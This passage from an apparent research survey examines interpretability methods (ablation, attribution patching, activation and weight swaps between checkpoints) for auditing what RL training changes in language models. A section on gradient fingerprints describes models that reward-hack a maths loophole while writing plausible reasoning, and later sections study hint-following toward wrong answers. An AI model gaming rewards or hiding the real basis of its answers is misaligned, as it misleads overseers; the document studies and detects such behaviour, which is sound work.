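Suppose a neuron has an activation of 6 when a prompt contains the word "burglary" and 4 when it doesn't, corresponding to doses of 1 and −1. Setting the neuron to zero on a prompt with the word gives a dose of −5, which goes far beyond simulating the word's absence, so any change in behaviour might be a reaction to a value the neuron never normally takes. Mean ablation over equal numbers of prompts with and without the word sets the neuron to 5, a dose of 0. But if the auditor averages over the RL training prompts, which all contained the word, the mean is 6 and the ablation does nothing. Resampling uses the neuron's activation from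 another prompt, so the dose is 1 or −1 depending on whether that prompt contains the word.

Ahmad and colleagues found that mean ablation is roughly neutral on average in their data but can give large doses to individual pairs whose activations differ only slightly. If the auditor suspects a particular cue, the cleanest replacement is usually the component's activation on the same prompt without that cue.

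### Estimating many effects at once

Patching k components on n prompts takes on the order of n × k runs of the model, as *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) points out. Attribution patching estimates all the effects for a pair of prompts from two forward passes and one backward pass, according to the survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025). Let M be a number that measures the behaviour, such as the log-odds of refusing. If a component's activation changes from h to h′, the estimate is

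M(h′) − M(h) ≈ (h′ − h) · ∇h M

Attribution estimates the effect of removing a pathway by multiplying the difference in activation, between h and h′, by the gradient of the behaviour measure M. The estimate is exact if M is linear between h and h′, but can be far off if M curves. In the example, if M is the probability of refusing, attribution estimates that removing the word pathway lowers it by 28 percentage points, while the real drop is 74. The estimate is too small because the model already refuses 92% of the time, where the sigmoid is nearly flat. With log-odds as the measure, the estimate is exact.

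Edge attribution applies the same idea to the connections between components. Each component reads the sum of what earlier components have added to the residual stream, so the edge from component u to component v represents u's contribution to v's input. The edge's score is the change in u's output multiplied by the gradient of M with respect to v's input. The scores can suggest a route from the cue to the behaviour, but a chain of high-scoring edges doesn't prove that the same information travels along the whole chain.

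*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compares these scores with real patching and reports a fairly weak correlation (R² = 0.27). The best-fitting line has a slope of 0.53, from which the researchers inferred that attribution makes effects look about twice as large as they are. But an R² of 0.27 means a correlation of 0.52, so a slope of 0.53 implies that the two sets of scores are almost equally spread out. Scatter alone would produce such a slope, so it isn't evidence of a general twofold error. For several extreme edges, however, the researchers tracked the behaviour measure as the activation moved from one value to the other, and found a curve that the straight-line estimate overshoots.

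The opposite error occurs where the measure is flat at the starting point. *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes how the gradient there can be close to zero even though the edge matters. A variant of edge attribution therefore borrows from integrated gradients, an older method for explaining a network's output that *MINAR* (2026) traces to Sundararajan and colleagues' work of 2017. It averages the gradient over points on the way to the replacement:

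(h′ − h) · ∫₀¹ ∇M(h + t(h′ − h)) dt

If h contains all the activations being changed, the contributions of its parts add up to the total change in M. Even then, a part's contribution doesn't show how M would change if only that part changed.

Attribution graphs trace a behaviour through named features. For a single prompt, researchers replace the model's MLPs with sparse features that approximate them, hold the attention patterns fixed, and calculate how strongly each feature affects later features and the output. The graph can suggest that the word "burglary" activates a feature for crime, which then activates one for refusal. It doesn't explain why the attention heads attended to particular tokens, since the patterns are fixed, or what the features fail to reconstruct. A graph for one prompt also may not apply to another, so an auditor still needs to test its connections by intervening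 in the original model.

### When either pathway is enough

Suppose a behaviour has strength min(1, a + b), where a and b are the contributions of the harm pathway and the word pathway, and both equal 1. The sum is 2, which is above the maximum of 1, so a small change in either contribution has no effect and both gradients are zero. Removing either pathway alone also changes nothing, because the other can produce the full behaviour. Removing both eliminates the behaviour.

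The table compares this with two other rules that give the same behaviour when both pathways are on.

| Rule, with a = b = 1 | Estimated drop from removing one | Actual drop from removing one | Drop from removing both | Integrated-gradients share of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| min(1, a + b): either is enough | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| (a + b) / 2: each contributes half | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| a × b: both are needed | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

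Integrated gradients detects the redundant pathways if it lowers both together. Both gradients are zero until the sum of the pathways falls to 1, and both are 1 for the rest of the way, so each pathway gets a share of 0.5. But these shares are the same under all three rules, so the auditor can't use them to tell whether a pathway is needed. If the method lowers only one pathway while the other stays at 1, that pathway's gradient is zero throughout, and so is its share.

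Either the word pathway or the harm pathway is enough to make the model refuse, so it will wrongly refuse harmless questions that contain the word. If an auditor removes only the word pathway and tests a harmful prompt that contains the word, the model still refuses, and the auditor might conclude that it refuses because of the harm. Removing only the harm pathway could likewise lead the auditor to conclude that it refuses because of the word. The auditor therefore has to remove the pathways singly and together. The auditor can also expose the redundancy by ablating on prompts that contain only one of the cues. On a harmless prompt with the word, the harm pathway is already off, so removing the word pathway stops the refusal.

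Joint removal requires many tests when the auditor has no short list of rivals. A hundred components make 4,950 pairs, and a behaviour with three sufficient pathways would survive the removal of any two. Ahmad and colleagues mention concurrent work by Gong and colleagues, who search more selectively. They first remove the main set of components, then look for others whose ablation now has a larger effect than before.

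### Compensation by later layers

In the min rule, removing the first pathway doesn't change how active the second one is. In a real network, removing one component changes the input to every later one, and some of them may respond in ways that hide the damage. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in *The Hydra Effect*, using a Chinchilla model with 7 billion weights and 1,209 factual prompts. They measured each layer's direct effect, which is what its output adds to the score of the model's top answer if nothing else changes. They also measured its total effect by replacing its output with its output on another prompt and letting later layers respond.

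For most prompts and layers, the total effect of removing a layer was smaller than its direct effect, even though removal takes away the layer's own contribution and may also disrupt later layers. When the researchers ablated attention layer 18, for example, attention layer 20 contributed more to the answer. Late MLPs, which often reduce the score of the top answer, also reduced it less. These responses were strongest at the middle layers, where they made up for about 70% of the loss. At that rate, ablating a layer that directly adds 10 to the score would lower the score by only about 3. McGrath and colleagues caution against treating a weak ablation effect as proof that a component is unimportant.

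Part of this may come from normalization, which rescales the residual stream before a layer reads it. Removing a component can make the stream smaller, and the rescaling then enlarges what remains. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports that such rescaling can make up for around 30% of an attention head's direct effect on average. Because the data were very noisy, the researchers limited each percentage to between 0 and 100 before averaging, which can raise the average by turning negative values into zeros.

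Ahmad and colleagues argue that what looks like repair is a response that was there all along. They asked four instruction-tuned models whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each model that carried just over half of the effect on the verdict. They then gave these neurons different doses and measured the contribution of other components downstream. A backup that switches on when the signal is lost would contribute nothing extra until the signal became weak enough. Instead, the contributions changed roughly in a straight line:

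contribution = own + γλ

A component with a negative slope γ is a counterweight, meaning that it opposes the main signal in the intact model and opposes it less as the signal weakens. Of 81 components tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted to three doses predicted the contributions at held-out doses, with R² between 0.65 and 0.91. Normalization accounted for at most 4.5% of the compensation.

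The evidence for counterweights is good on this task, but the researchers looked only at single-token verdicts and selected most of their components for links to words about truth. They claim a linear effect only for doses between −1 and 1, so they could have missed a backup that responds only to more extreme damage. Other tasks may also contain nonlinear redundancy like the min rule.

Whether an ablation is misleading depends on how the rest of the model compensates for the component. Suppose a component adds 10 to the score when a cue is present, and a counterweight subtracts 7. Removing the cue from the prompt removes both contributions and lowers the score by 3, and so does ablating the component. The small ablation effect then accurately measures how much the behaviour depends on the cue. If the compensation came instead from a backup that reacts only to damage, removing the cue would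 lower the score by 10, while the ablation would still lower it by 3. An auditor who can edit the cue can compare the two effects to see whether the ablation is misleading.

### Patches that create an effect

Compensation can make an important component seem unimportant, but patching can also make an unimportant one seem important. The risk arises when the auditor patches a single direction within an activation. For a direction v of length 1, Makelov and colleagues write the patch from prompt A into prompt B as

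h_B + (v · h_A − v · h_B) v

Patching an activation along a single direction can change the output through a route that neither prompt uses. For example, an activation might have two numbers. The first is 2 if the prompt contains a cue and −2 if it doesn't, but no later layer reads it. The second could change the output, but is 0 with or without the cue. Replacing the whole activation (−2, 0) with (2, 0) therefore has no effect on the output. Patching only along the diagonal direction, (1, 1)/√2, does have an effect. The two activations differ by 4/√2 along this direction, so the patch adds (2, 2) and the activation becomes (0, 2). The cue's effect on the first number has been carried into the second, which changes the output.

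Makelov and colleagues found a patching result in GPT-2 that was probably an illusion. When a sentence says that Mary and John went shopping, then breaks off before naming the person John handed a drink to, the model completes it with "Mary", the name that appeared only once. The researchers used distributed alignment search, which learns the direction along which patching best produces a desired answer. It found a direction in an MLP layer that seemed to encode the order of the names, although earlier work had found that this layer contributed very little to the task. To test such a direction, they remove the part that later weights can't read and patch along the rest. If most of the effect disappears, the original result was probably an illusion. They also consider patches to the residual stream less prone to this illusion.

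Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that this test can reject genuine directions. They use a tiny network that copies its input x to hidden units 1 and 3, leaves unit 2 at zero, and outputs unit 3 plus twice unit 2. Unit 3 carries the signal, but the part of its direction that lies along the output weights is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along this vector keeps only 20% of the effect.

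The 20% comes from using a vector shorter than 1 in a formula that requires a length of 1. Wu and colleagues mention that the original code rescales the vector, and say this makes the illusion look even larger. In this example rescaling does the opposite, because the rescaled patch keeps 100% of the effect. It also keeps 100% for the direction that mixes units 1 and 2, which Makelov and colleagues consider illusory. Only one direction can affect this network's output, so the readable part is the same in both cases, and the example can't show whether the test works. Wu and colleagues' general point still stands, since even unit 3's genuine direction lies largely in a part of the space that doesn't affect the output.

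They also object that patching the GPT-2 direction made the model give the intended name at most 4.2% of the time, which they regard as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues instead measured how much the patch narrowed the gap between the two names' scores. A patch can narrow this gap considerably and still rarely change which name scores higher, so the two measurements are compatible.

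In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) offer a simpler reference, the effect of patching the whole activation at the same place. They prove that, to first order, the effects of patching an activation's perpendicular parts add up to the effect of patching the whole. Patching one part can therefore have a larger effect than patching the whole only if patching the rest has an opposing effect. In the example with two numbers, the diagonal patch raises the second number by 2 and a patch along the other diagonal lowers it by 2, which matches the full patch's total effect of zero.

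They also show that the excess often comes from the usual DAS training objective, which keeps rewarding a larger effect. On a film-review task in Qwen2.5-0.5B, DAS at the last state before the output found a direction with three times the effect of switching the entire input. When they changed the objective to target the effect of switching the entire input, most of the excess disappeared, and this held across fourteen models. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) avoids rewarding large effects by choosing subspaces that are as independent of each other as possible.

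An auditor should compare any learned direction with the whole activation before trusting it, since the comparison takes little compute. But a direction that passes isn't necessarily genuine, and the whole activation can have zero effect for more than one reason. Another pathway may be doing the same job elsewhere, as in the min rule. Or two parts of the activation may cancel out, in which case the behaviour doesn't depend on them now but could after further training that strengthens only one of them.

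The same problem affects edits to the weights. Makelov and colleagues show that patching along one direction is roughly equivalent to a rank-1 change to a weight matrix. An auditor who stops a behaviour by editing a layer has found a layer that can control it, but the behaviour may normally arise elsewhere.

### Edge attribution before and after RL

Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry*, used edge attribution to compare models of about 7 billion weights before and after further training. Two pairs used GRPO, one used PPO (another policy-gradient method) and one used repeated rounds of DPO. All four had started from models already fine-tuned on example outputs. If O is what an earlier component adds to a later component's input H, the score of the edge between them is

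−O · ∇H L

This estimates how much the loss L would rise if O were set to zero. L is the average negative log-probability the model assigns to the tokens of its own solution, up to a chosen length. The researchers used maths problems that both models in a pair had solved with solutions of similar length.

Three numbers summarize the scores. Intensity is the average size of an edge's score. Entropy measures how widely the sizes are spread over the bins of a histogram, and kurtosis is high when a few edges have extreme scores. The table gives the results on GSM8K for text up to half the average solution length.

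| Model pair | Intensity (× 10⁻⁴), before / after | Entropy, before / after | Kurtosis, before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math, GRPO | 5.76 / 6.52 | 0.137 / 0.323 | 402 / 249 |
| Mistral, PPO | 3.01 / 3.60 | 0.169 / 0.266 | 316 / 218 |
| Qwen2.5, DPO | 4.94 / 4.90 | 0.114 / 0.128 | 781 / 673 |

The second GRPO pair, tested only on shorter texts because of memory limits, changed in the same directions as the first. Some GRPO and PPO results were exceptions, mostly with short texts. After DPO, intensity had no consistent trend and entropy sometimes fell, although kurtosis always fell. Zhang and colleagues conclude that online RL, in which the model learns from answers it samples during training, engages more pathways and uses them in more varied ways.

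The DPO result comes from a single pair, so it could reflect that model or its training data. Entropy and kurtosis also measure overlapping things. The entropies are so low that most edges must fall into the same bin, so both measures probably depend heavily on how far a few large edges stand out from the rest.

To test whether these changes cause better performance, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct at two sampling temperatures, which control how random its answers are. The internal measures changed more at a temperature of 0.6 than at 1.0, and accuracy was also higher, at 51.2% compared with 36.5%. The researchers take this as support for the idea that the internal changes improve performance. But temperature affects everything the model learns, so better learning could have produced both the higher accuracy and the larger internal changes.

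Even if the trend is real, it can't identify the reason for a behaviour. In the two-pathway example, the harm and word pathways have log-odds effects of 1 and 4 in one trained model, and 4 and 1 in its twin. Average size, entropy and kurtosis ignore which edge has which score, so they are identical for the two models and can't be used to tell whether RL strengthened the intended reason or a correlate. An audit using edge attribution would have to track individual edges, replace the loss with a measure of the behaviour in question, and compare prompts with and without the suspected cue. The highest-scoring edges would then be candidates for ablation.

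### Gradient fingerprints

In *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) use gradients to classify individual answers. They focus on models that exploit a loophole but write plausible reasoning, a problem for which they cite Lindsey and colleagues' work with attribution graphs. Their method, GRIFT, computes which change to the weights would make the model's written reasoning more likely, given the prompt. Apart from sign and scale, this is the gradient in the RL update rule, so answers that would push the weights in similar directions get similar fingerprints.

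The full gradient is too large to work with, so GRIFT attaches small sets of extra weights to the five layers where the activations change most and computes the gradient only for these weights. It compresses this gradient to 1,024 numbers by random projection and scales it to length 1. It then sorts the answers into two clusters based on the resulting vectors. A strong language model reads the 16 most typical answers in each cluster and judges which cluster contains the hacks. GRIFT scores every other answer based on its distance from the two cluster centres.

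In the maths experiment, each prompt contained the correct answer disguised as a problem number. To find the hacks, the researchers replaced this number with a wrong one. An answer counted as honest if the model still solved the problem and as a hack if it succeeded only with the correct number. After five training steps, 80% of the answers in one cluster were honest, compared with 36% in the other. In a similar coding experiment, the figures were 55% to 59% in one cluster and below 10% in the other. The fingerprints therefore contain information about hacking. Clusters based on hidden activations from the same layers did somewhat worse on the maths problems during the first 15 steps, with F1 scores of 0.61 to 0.66, compared with 0.67 to 0.77 for GRIFT.

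By step 20, over 90% of the answers were hacks and GRIFT's F1 had fallen to 0.16. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to the clustering method, which prefers groups of similar size. As with Wilhelm and colleagues' monitor, the F1 scores are hard to judge on their own. A published count for step 5 lists 109 hacks and 261 honest answers. If honest answers are the positive class, labelling every answer honest would give an F1 of 0.83, higher than GRIFT's 0.77.

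Using GRIFT as a filter gives clearer evidence that it is useful. The researchers stopped RL before hacking took over, sampled new answers, and fine-tuned the model on correct ones that GRIFT judged honest. Accuracy on maths problems under the test with wrong numbers rose from 30.5% to 37.1%, compared with 32.0% after fine-tuning on randomly chosen correct answers. Continuing RL without a filter reduced it to 5.7%, and training without the loophole gave 48.4%. On coding problems, fine-tuning on answers selected by GRIFT raised accuracy from 19.6% to 23.3%, while random selection lowered it to 15.9%.

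GRIFT can separate answers only if the model produced them in different ways. If every answer in an RL run depends on the same mixture of harm and the word "burglary", GRIFT has no separate groups to find. Someone also has to read examples from each cluster to work out what it means. The random projection mixes the weights together, so a fingerprint doesn't reveal which component produced an answer. An auditor could use GRIFT to choose answers worth investigating, then look for the responsible components by patching and ablation.

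## Moving parts and directions between checkpoints

Ablation shows which components a trained model needs, but not how much of that need came from training. An auditor with two checkpoints can test this by copying a part from one (the donor) into the other (the receiver) and measuring how much the receiver's behaviour shifts toward the donor's. If RL changed a behaviour by changing that part, the older checkpoint should behave more like the newer one when it receives the newer part, and the reverse swap should undo some of the change.

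### The moved fraction

Let S be a measure of the behaviour, such as the refusal rate. The moved fraction is

M = (S[receiver with the donor's part] − S[receiver]) / (S[donor] − S[receiver])

M is 0 if the swap does nothing and 1 if the receiver reaches the donor's level. A negative M means the behaviour moved away from that level, and a value above 1 means it overshot.

In the two-pathway example, training raised the harm pathway from 0.2 to 1 and the word pathway from 0.8 to 4, and refusals rose from 18% to 92%. The table shows what happens if an auditor swaps one pathway at a time.

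| Pathway swapped | Starting checkpoint with the trained pathway | M | Trained checkpoint with the starting pathway | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word | refuses 85% | 0.89 | refuses 33% | 0.80 |
| Harm | refuses 33% | 0.20 | refuses 85% | 0.11 |

Measured in log-odds, M is 0.8 for the word and 0.2 for harm in both directions, because the strengths add up. In the twin model, the values are reversed. These figures come from the original training prompts, on which the twins behave identically, so a swap can tell them apart without any new prompts. But the auditor has to know which parts of the network make up each pathway.

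M measures a pathway's share of the change in behaviour, which can differ from how much the behaviour depends on that pathway. Suppose the harm pathway has a strength of 3 before and after training, while the word pathway grows from 0 to 1. The word pathway then accounts for the whole change (M = 1), but the harm pathway still supplies three quarters of the total strength. M is also unreliable when the two checkpoints behave almost alike. If their scores differ by 6 points, a 1-point error in the hybrid's score changes M by about 0.17.

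### Weights, activations and text

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) introduced cross-model activation patching, which copies a component's activation from one model into another while both read the same input. The study compared Llama-7B with two fine-tuned versions that were better at tracking the objects described in a text. Copying the outputs of one group of attention heads from either fine-tuned version was enough to raise Llama-7B to that version's performance. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) applied a similar method to attention patterns, the weights that determine how much each token draws on the others. Both studies concern fine-tuning on a particular task, not RL.

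Copying a layer's activations can move a behaviour even if RL never changed that layer's weights. Suppose RL changed only layer 5, which now passes on a stronger signal for the word "burglary". Layer 20's activations already contain the stronger signal, so copying them would move the new behaviour, but copying layer 20's weights would move nothing because RL left them alone. *Weight Patching* (2026) therefore treats activation swaps as a way to find where a signal flows after another component has written it, and uses weight swaps to look for the source.

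How much the weights changed doesn't show where the behaviour changed either. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) compares two endpoints of RL on code and finds nearly the same amount of weight change in almost all of their 64 layers. When the researchers combined layers from both into hybrid models, the middle half of the layers produced the full shift in behaviour, and eight layers in the middle produced about half of it. The first and last quarters had almost no effect.

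Sometimes a piece of text carries an RL gain. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) swaps the openings of answers between the base version of Olmo-3-7B and a version that RL trained directly from it. On the maths test MATH-500, the base model got 41.7% right and the RL model 75.1%. The base model got 77.7% right when it continued the RL model's openings, and the RL model got 43.7% right when it continued the base model's. The moved fractions are 1.08 and 0.94, so nearly all of the RL gain on this test depends on how the answer begins. Forcing the base model to start with a short cue worked as well as giving it the RL model's opening.

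This fits Venhoff and colleagues' view that RL mainly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has. The auditor still has to explain why the RL model writes that opening. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) looks for such a switch in the activations. RL raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-weight model from 18.9% to 41.1%. The researchers identified eight dimensions that separate the model's "thinking" mode from its mode without thinking, and swapped only these between the two checkpoints during generation. Swapping in one direction removed much of the RL model's gain, and swapping in the other transferred much of it to the original model.

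A swap can transfer most of the difference between two checkpoints without explaining it. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026), a base model scored 36.3%. Giving it a fine-tuned model's coordinates in a plane with a known mathematical meaning raised its score only to 37.3%. Giving it a small set of directions chosen because the two models differed along them raised its score to 73.0%. The swap doesn't show what these directions represent, so the auditor would still have to work that out.

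Hybrids can also behave in ways that neither checkpoint does. In one experiment from *Represented but misread* (2026), a base model that received a fine-tuned model's activations reached −0.48 on the study's measure, far past the fine-tuned model's own −0.04. An auditor should therefore swap in both directions and check that the hybrid still answers ordinary questions. Swapping other parts of the same size can show whether any disturbance would have had the same effect.

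### Wrong hints and the heads that follow them

*Many Biases, One Circuit* uses such tests to trace hint-following in multiple-choice questions across successive checkpoints of two training pipelines. Each hint points to a wrong option and may be a user's remark ("I think the answer is B"), an earlier answer falsely attributed to the model, an irrelevant fact about the wrong option, or an earlier copy of the question with a wrong label. An answer counts as a hint error if the model is right without the hint and picks the hinted option with it.

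To find the heads responsible, the researchers replaced each head's output at the last token of the prompt with its output on the same prompt without the hint. They then ranked the heads by how many errors each replacement reversed. Replacing the top eight together reversed 92% of held-out errors in Llama-3.1-8B, 85% in Qwen-2.5-7B and 69% in Gemma-2-9B, while replacing eight random heads reversed at most 8%. The Llama figure is slightly inflated, because the researchers had also used a fifth of its test errors to select the heads.

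The heads are largely the same for all four kinds of hint. In Llama and Gemma, heads selected using three kinds still reversed 60% to 98% of the errors on the fourth. But in the larger Qwen-2.5-14B, eight heads reversed only 44% of errors. When the models answered open questions instead of choosing a letter, the heads reversed 16% of errors in the small Gemma-2-2b and 7% in Llama, where a random set reversed 5%. In four of five models, removing the most important single head reduced hint errors by at most one percentage point more than removing a random one, as would be expected if the components were redundant.

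The researchers tested whether post-training had built hint-following into the weights of these heads. A head sets its attention by comparing one token's query with other tokens' keys, copies a mixture of those tokens' values, and uses its output weights to add the result to the residual stream. The researchers chose six heads, which overlap with the top eight but are not the same set. They divided the six into readers, which attend mostly to the letter of the hinted option, and writers, which attend mostly elsewhere but reverse many errors when patched. They then copied the six heads' query and output weights from the base model into aligned models.

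The copies changed little. The SFT checkpoint of Tulu-3-8B chose the hinted option on 80% of a fixed set of prompts before the copies and 81% to 82% afterwards. An instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2b fell from 100% to between 95% and 99%. To check that copied weights can matter, the researchers put the SFT checkpoint's first twelve layers into the base model. This raised hint-following from 21% to 90%, but it also raised accuracy without hints from 3% to 72%, so those layers provide much of the ability to answer questions in chat format at all.

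The copied heads still read their inputs from the rest of the receiving model. If training changed what earlier layers send to a head, the base model's version of that head will respond to the changed signal too. The experiment therefore shows only that the difference does not lie in the query and output weights of these six heads. It also tested SFT and instruction-tuned models, so it is not evidence about RL.

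Very little fine-tuning can make these heads active in chat format. The researchers fine-tuned the base version of Llama-3.1-8B on 200 ordinary assistant examples, none with hints. It then followed hints on 86% to 94% of the test prompts, more than the full SFT model trained on 939,000 examples. The eight heads found earlier accounted for 54% to 73% of the new errors. The base model already followed hints in plain text, so the fine-tuning probably extended an existing pathway to chat format.

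The researchers produced much the same effect with a single direction. They subtracted the base model's average activation at one early layer from the SFT model's, using prompts without hints, and added the difference to the base model. Hint-following rose from 18% to 87%, above the SFT model's 78%, while a random direction left it at 18%. Without a hint, the steered model answered 40% of questions correctly, compared with 79% for the SFT model, so the direction did not reproduce all the effects of SFT.

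### Swapping attention between DPO and RL

To isolate RL, the study compares each DPO checkpoint with the final checkpoint that RLVR trained from it. It measures the cue effect, which here is how much the hint raises the probability of the wrong option. The cue effect increased in 12 of 13 comparisons, by 0.9 to 11.6 percentage points, and 11 of these increases were significant after correction for multiple tests. It didn't change in Tulu-3-70B, but RL altered that model's weights 45 times less than it altered the 8B version's, so this result is weak evidence about RL at that size.

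The researchers then looked for the change in the attention patterns of Tulu-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B. They ran both checkpoints on the same prompt and recorded the patterns. They then replaced one checkpoint's patterns with the other's in six middle layers, directly below the first layer with a reader head. Everything else ran on the receiving checkpoint's own weights. The table gives M for hints of the form "I think the answer is B", on questions not used to set up the experiment.

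| Attention patterns swapped | Tulu: RL receives / DPO receives | OLMo: RL receives / DPO receives |
|---|---|---|
| Six middle layers | 0.72 / 0.73 | 0.61 / 0.62 |
| Reader layers | −0.29 / −0.27 | 0.53 / 0.52 |
| Layer with the main writer head | 0.68 / 0.64 | same layer as a reader |
| Middle layers and writer layer together | 0.88 / 0.89 | not applicable |

Swapping the middle layers moved 61% to 73% of the difference in both directions and did not damage any correct answers to questions without hints. In Tulu, the fractions moved by swapping the middle layers and the writer layer separately add up to about 1.4, but swapping both together moved only about 0.9. Their effects must overlap, perhaps because the middle layers affect the answer partly through the writer layer.

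A correlation between checkpoints could have misled an auditor about Tulu's reader layers. On one set of test questions, Tulu's reader heads attended more often to the hinted letter after RL, which might have looked like the cause of the stronger cue effect. But giving the DPO checkpoint the RL checkpoint's attention in those layers made it follow hints less. In a separate test, scaling the readers' attention to the hint to match the other checkpoint's did not move Tulu's behaviour towards the donor's. One reason may be that a head often attends to an option's letter because the model is already about to choose it.

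Queries accounted for much of the change. Swapping them alone in the middle layers gave M between 0.46 and 0.57. In Tulu, adding one fixed vector to the queries in each layer, the same for every prompt, worked as well as a full query swap. Part of what RL did to Tulu was therefore equivalent to a constant adjustment at the last token of the prompt. In OLMo, the fixed vectors had less than half the effect of swapping the queries, so its change must depend more on the prompt.

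### Why the first controls failed

A swap might move the behaviour just because replacing attention patterns disturbs the model. To check for this, the researchers also ran control swaps in other layers, excluding the six middle layers and the reader layers. They decided before seeing the results that swapping the six middle layers had to move more than twice as much of the difference as the strongest control.

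Tulu failed this rule because some of its random sets included layer 17, which contains the main writer head, and moved 0.63 to 0.74 of the difference. The rule had excluded the reader layers from the controls but not the writer layer. Ten other sets with no middle, reader or writer layer had M between −0.29 and 0.14.

In a second round, the researchers drew 20 new random sets of six layers for each model, also excluding the writer layer, and tested each set in both directions. In all 80 tests, M stayed between −0.3 and 0.3, the range they defined as no transfer.

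The second round is good evidence that disturbing six arbitrary layers does not produce the effect. It supports a narrower claim than the original rule would have, because the researchers decided to exclude the writer layer after seeing it work on the same questions. The middle layers are one place where the RL change can be moved, and in Tulu the writer layer works almost as well. This makes an auditor's list of responsible layers less definite, but it doesn't much weaken the conclusion that the change acts through the part of the network already linked to hints.

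M was between 0.48 and 0.78 for two other kinds of hint, which the researchers had not used to find the heads, in the three cases where the checkpoints measurably differed. One control reached 0.47 in these cases, and the researchers relaxed the rule before running more controls. They report that the study failed to meet 13 preset rules in total, and they kept the rules in a project log without outside timestamps. The swaps used only one pair of checkpoints per pipeline and fewer than 60 questions each. Since M is similar in both directions and both pipelines, the result is unlikely to be due to chance, but the exact percentages could easily change with more data.

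### A by-product of the reward

RLVR would not reward following a hint to a wrong answer, so the stronger cue effect was a by-product of training. The attention swap therefore traces a change that RL caused, but not the pathway RL strengthened for the behaviour it rewarded.

RL might have strengthened attention to the prompt in general, which would help whenever the prompt contains something useful. The heads don't seem to distinguish correct hints from wrong ones. In Gemma-2-2b, cutting attention to the hint to a tenth removed 75% of the extra errors from wrong hints and 76% of the extra accuracy from correct ones. But no experiment in the study tests which aspect of the reward led to the change.

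The by-product may also matter less in normal use. The researchers mostly read the model's choice of letter directly after the prompt, before it could reason. When Tulu reasoned first about arithmetic, it followed wrong hints 19% of the time after DPO and 1% after RL. On knowledge questions, the figures were 63% and 65%. RL made hints influence the model's immediate answers more, but the arithmetic result suggests that it also made the model better at using reasoning to reject wrong hints.

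### Evidence that contradicts memory

Choosing what the prompt says over what the model remembers is an error if the prompt contains a bad guess, but it is what a user wants if the prompt contains an up-to-date document. Gupta and Gupta (2026), in *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, studied this second case. They first collected facts that Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct answers correctly from memory. Then they gave it prompts of the form "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome. The Eiffel Tower is in" and recorded whether it continued with the prompt's answer or the remembered one. Their main measure is

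update rate = answers from the prompt / (answers from the prompt + answers from memory)

The starting checkpoint was already instruction-tuned and had an update rate of 55.8% on 1,089 facts. Gupta and Gupta trained nine versions of it, five with GRPO, three with SFT and one with DPO. The table shows the average change over four random seeds for the main versions.

| Training | Change in update rate (points) | 95% interval |
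|---|---|---|
| GRPO, rewarded for correct answers | +0.6 | 0.0 to 1.2 |
| GRPO, same reward, prompt stresses evidence | +1.7 | −0.8 to 4.1 |
| DPO on pairs that favour the prompt's answer | +9.2 | 8.4 to 9.9 |

SFT on examples where the prompt contradicts memory added 6.3 points, 4.4 more than SFT on ordinary examples did. DPO raised the update rate from 58.6% to 96.4% on new questions of the kind used in its training.

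GRPO raised the score it was rewarded for by 0.120, from 0.442 to 0.563. This score was the F1 between the model's answer and the reference answer, here a measure of how many words they share, on questions that come with passages of text. The training passages did not deliberately contradict what the model remembered, and where a passage and the model's memory agree, relying on either earns the same reward. Some of the gain may have come from other changes, such as shorter answers, since superfluous words reduce F1. GRPO apparently did not strengthen a general preference for the prompt over memory.

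This doesn't show that RL can't teach such a preference, because the versions differ in data and amount of training as well as method, and DPO's training pairs addressed the conflict directly. One GRPO version was also rewarded for giving the prompt's answer when it contradicted memory, but it gained only 0.8 points in a single run. GRPO can learn only from prompts whose sampled answers earn different rewards, and on about 61% of its training prompts the rewards were all the same. To address this, Gupta and Gupta first fine-tuned on 200 examples. The prompt's answer then appeared more often among the samples, but the share of prompts with identical rewards stayed near 62%, and GRPO added only 0.1 points. The lack of reward differences therefore remains a plausible explanation for GRPO's small gains.

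### A direction found before training

To find out whether the improvements used something already in the model, Gupta and Gupta estimated a direction before training. They took the difference in mean activations at layer 21 of 28 between questions where the starting checkpoint followed the prompt and questions where it followed memory. They later repeated this for several trained models, and the new directions were close to the original, with cosine similarities between 0.915 and 0.984.

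They also removed each of the model's 336 attention heads in turn to find the eight that mattered most when the prompt conflicted with the model's memory. When they repeated the search from scratch in six of the trained versions, they found seven or eight of the same heads each time. None of the original eight were among the eight most important heads for a related task, recalling facts without conflicting evidence. Removing the original eight also did nearly twenty times as much damage on the conflict task as on the recall task. The search is therefore unlikely to be just picking out heads that matter for every task.

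Agreement between heads and directions does not show that the improvements depend on them, so the researchers subtracted the original direction from the trained models' activations while the models answered questions. For comparison, they subtracted a random direction of the same length. The DPO model followed the prompt on 42.5% of questions with the original direction subtracted and 70.1% with the random one subtracted. For the model fine-tuned on conflicting examples, the figures were 26.7% and 67.2%.

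The drops are large, but they don't measure how much of the gain from training used this direction. On a similar set of questions, the starting checkpoint followed the prompt 46.7% of the time, so subtraction left both models below where they began and presumably suppressed some of the original ability as well. In the two-pathway example, removing the harm pathway reduces refusals even if most of the increase came from the word. A clearer test would be to subtract the same amount from the starting checkpoint and check whether the trained models lose more. Subtraction also made answers less decisive. 41% of the DPO model's answers didn't clearly choose either side, compared with 27% under a random direction.

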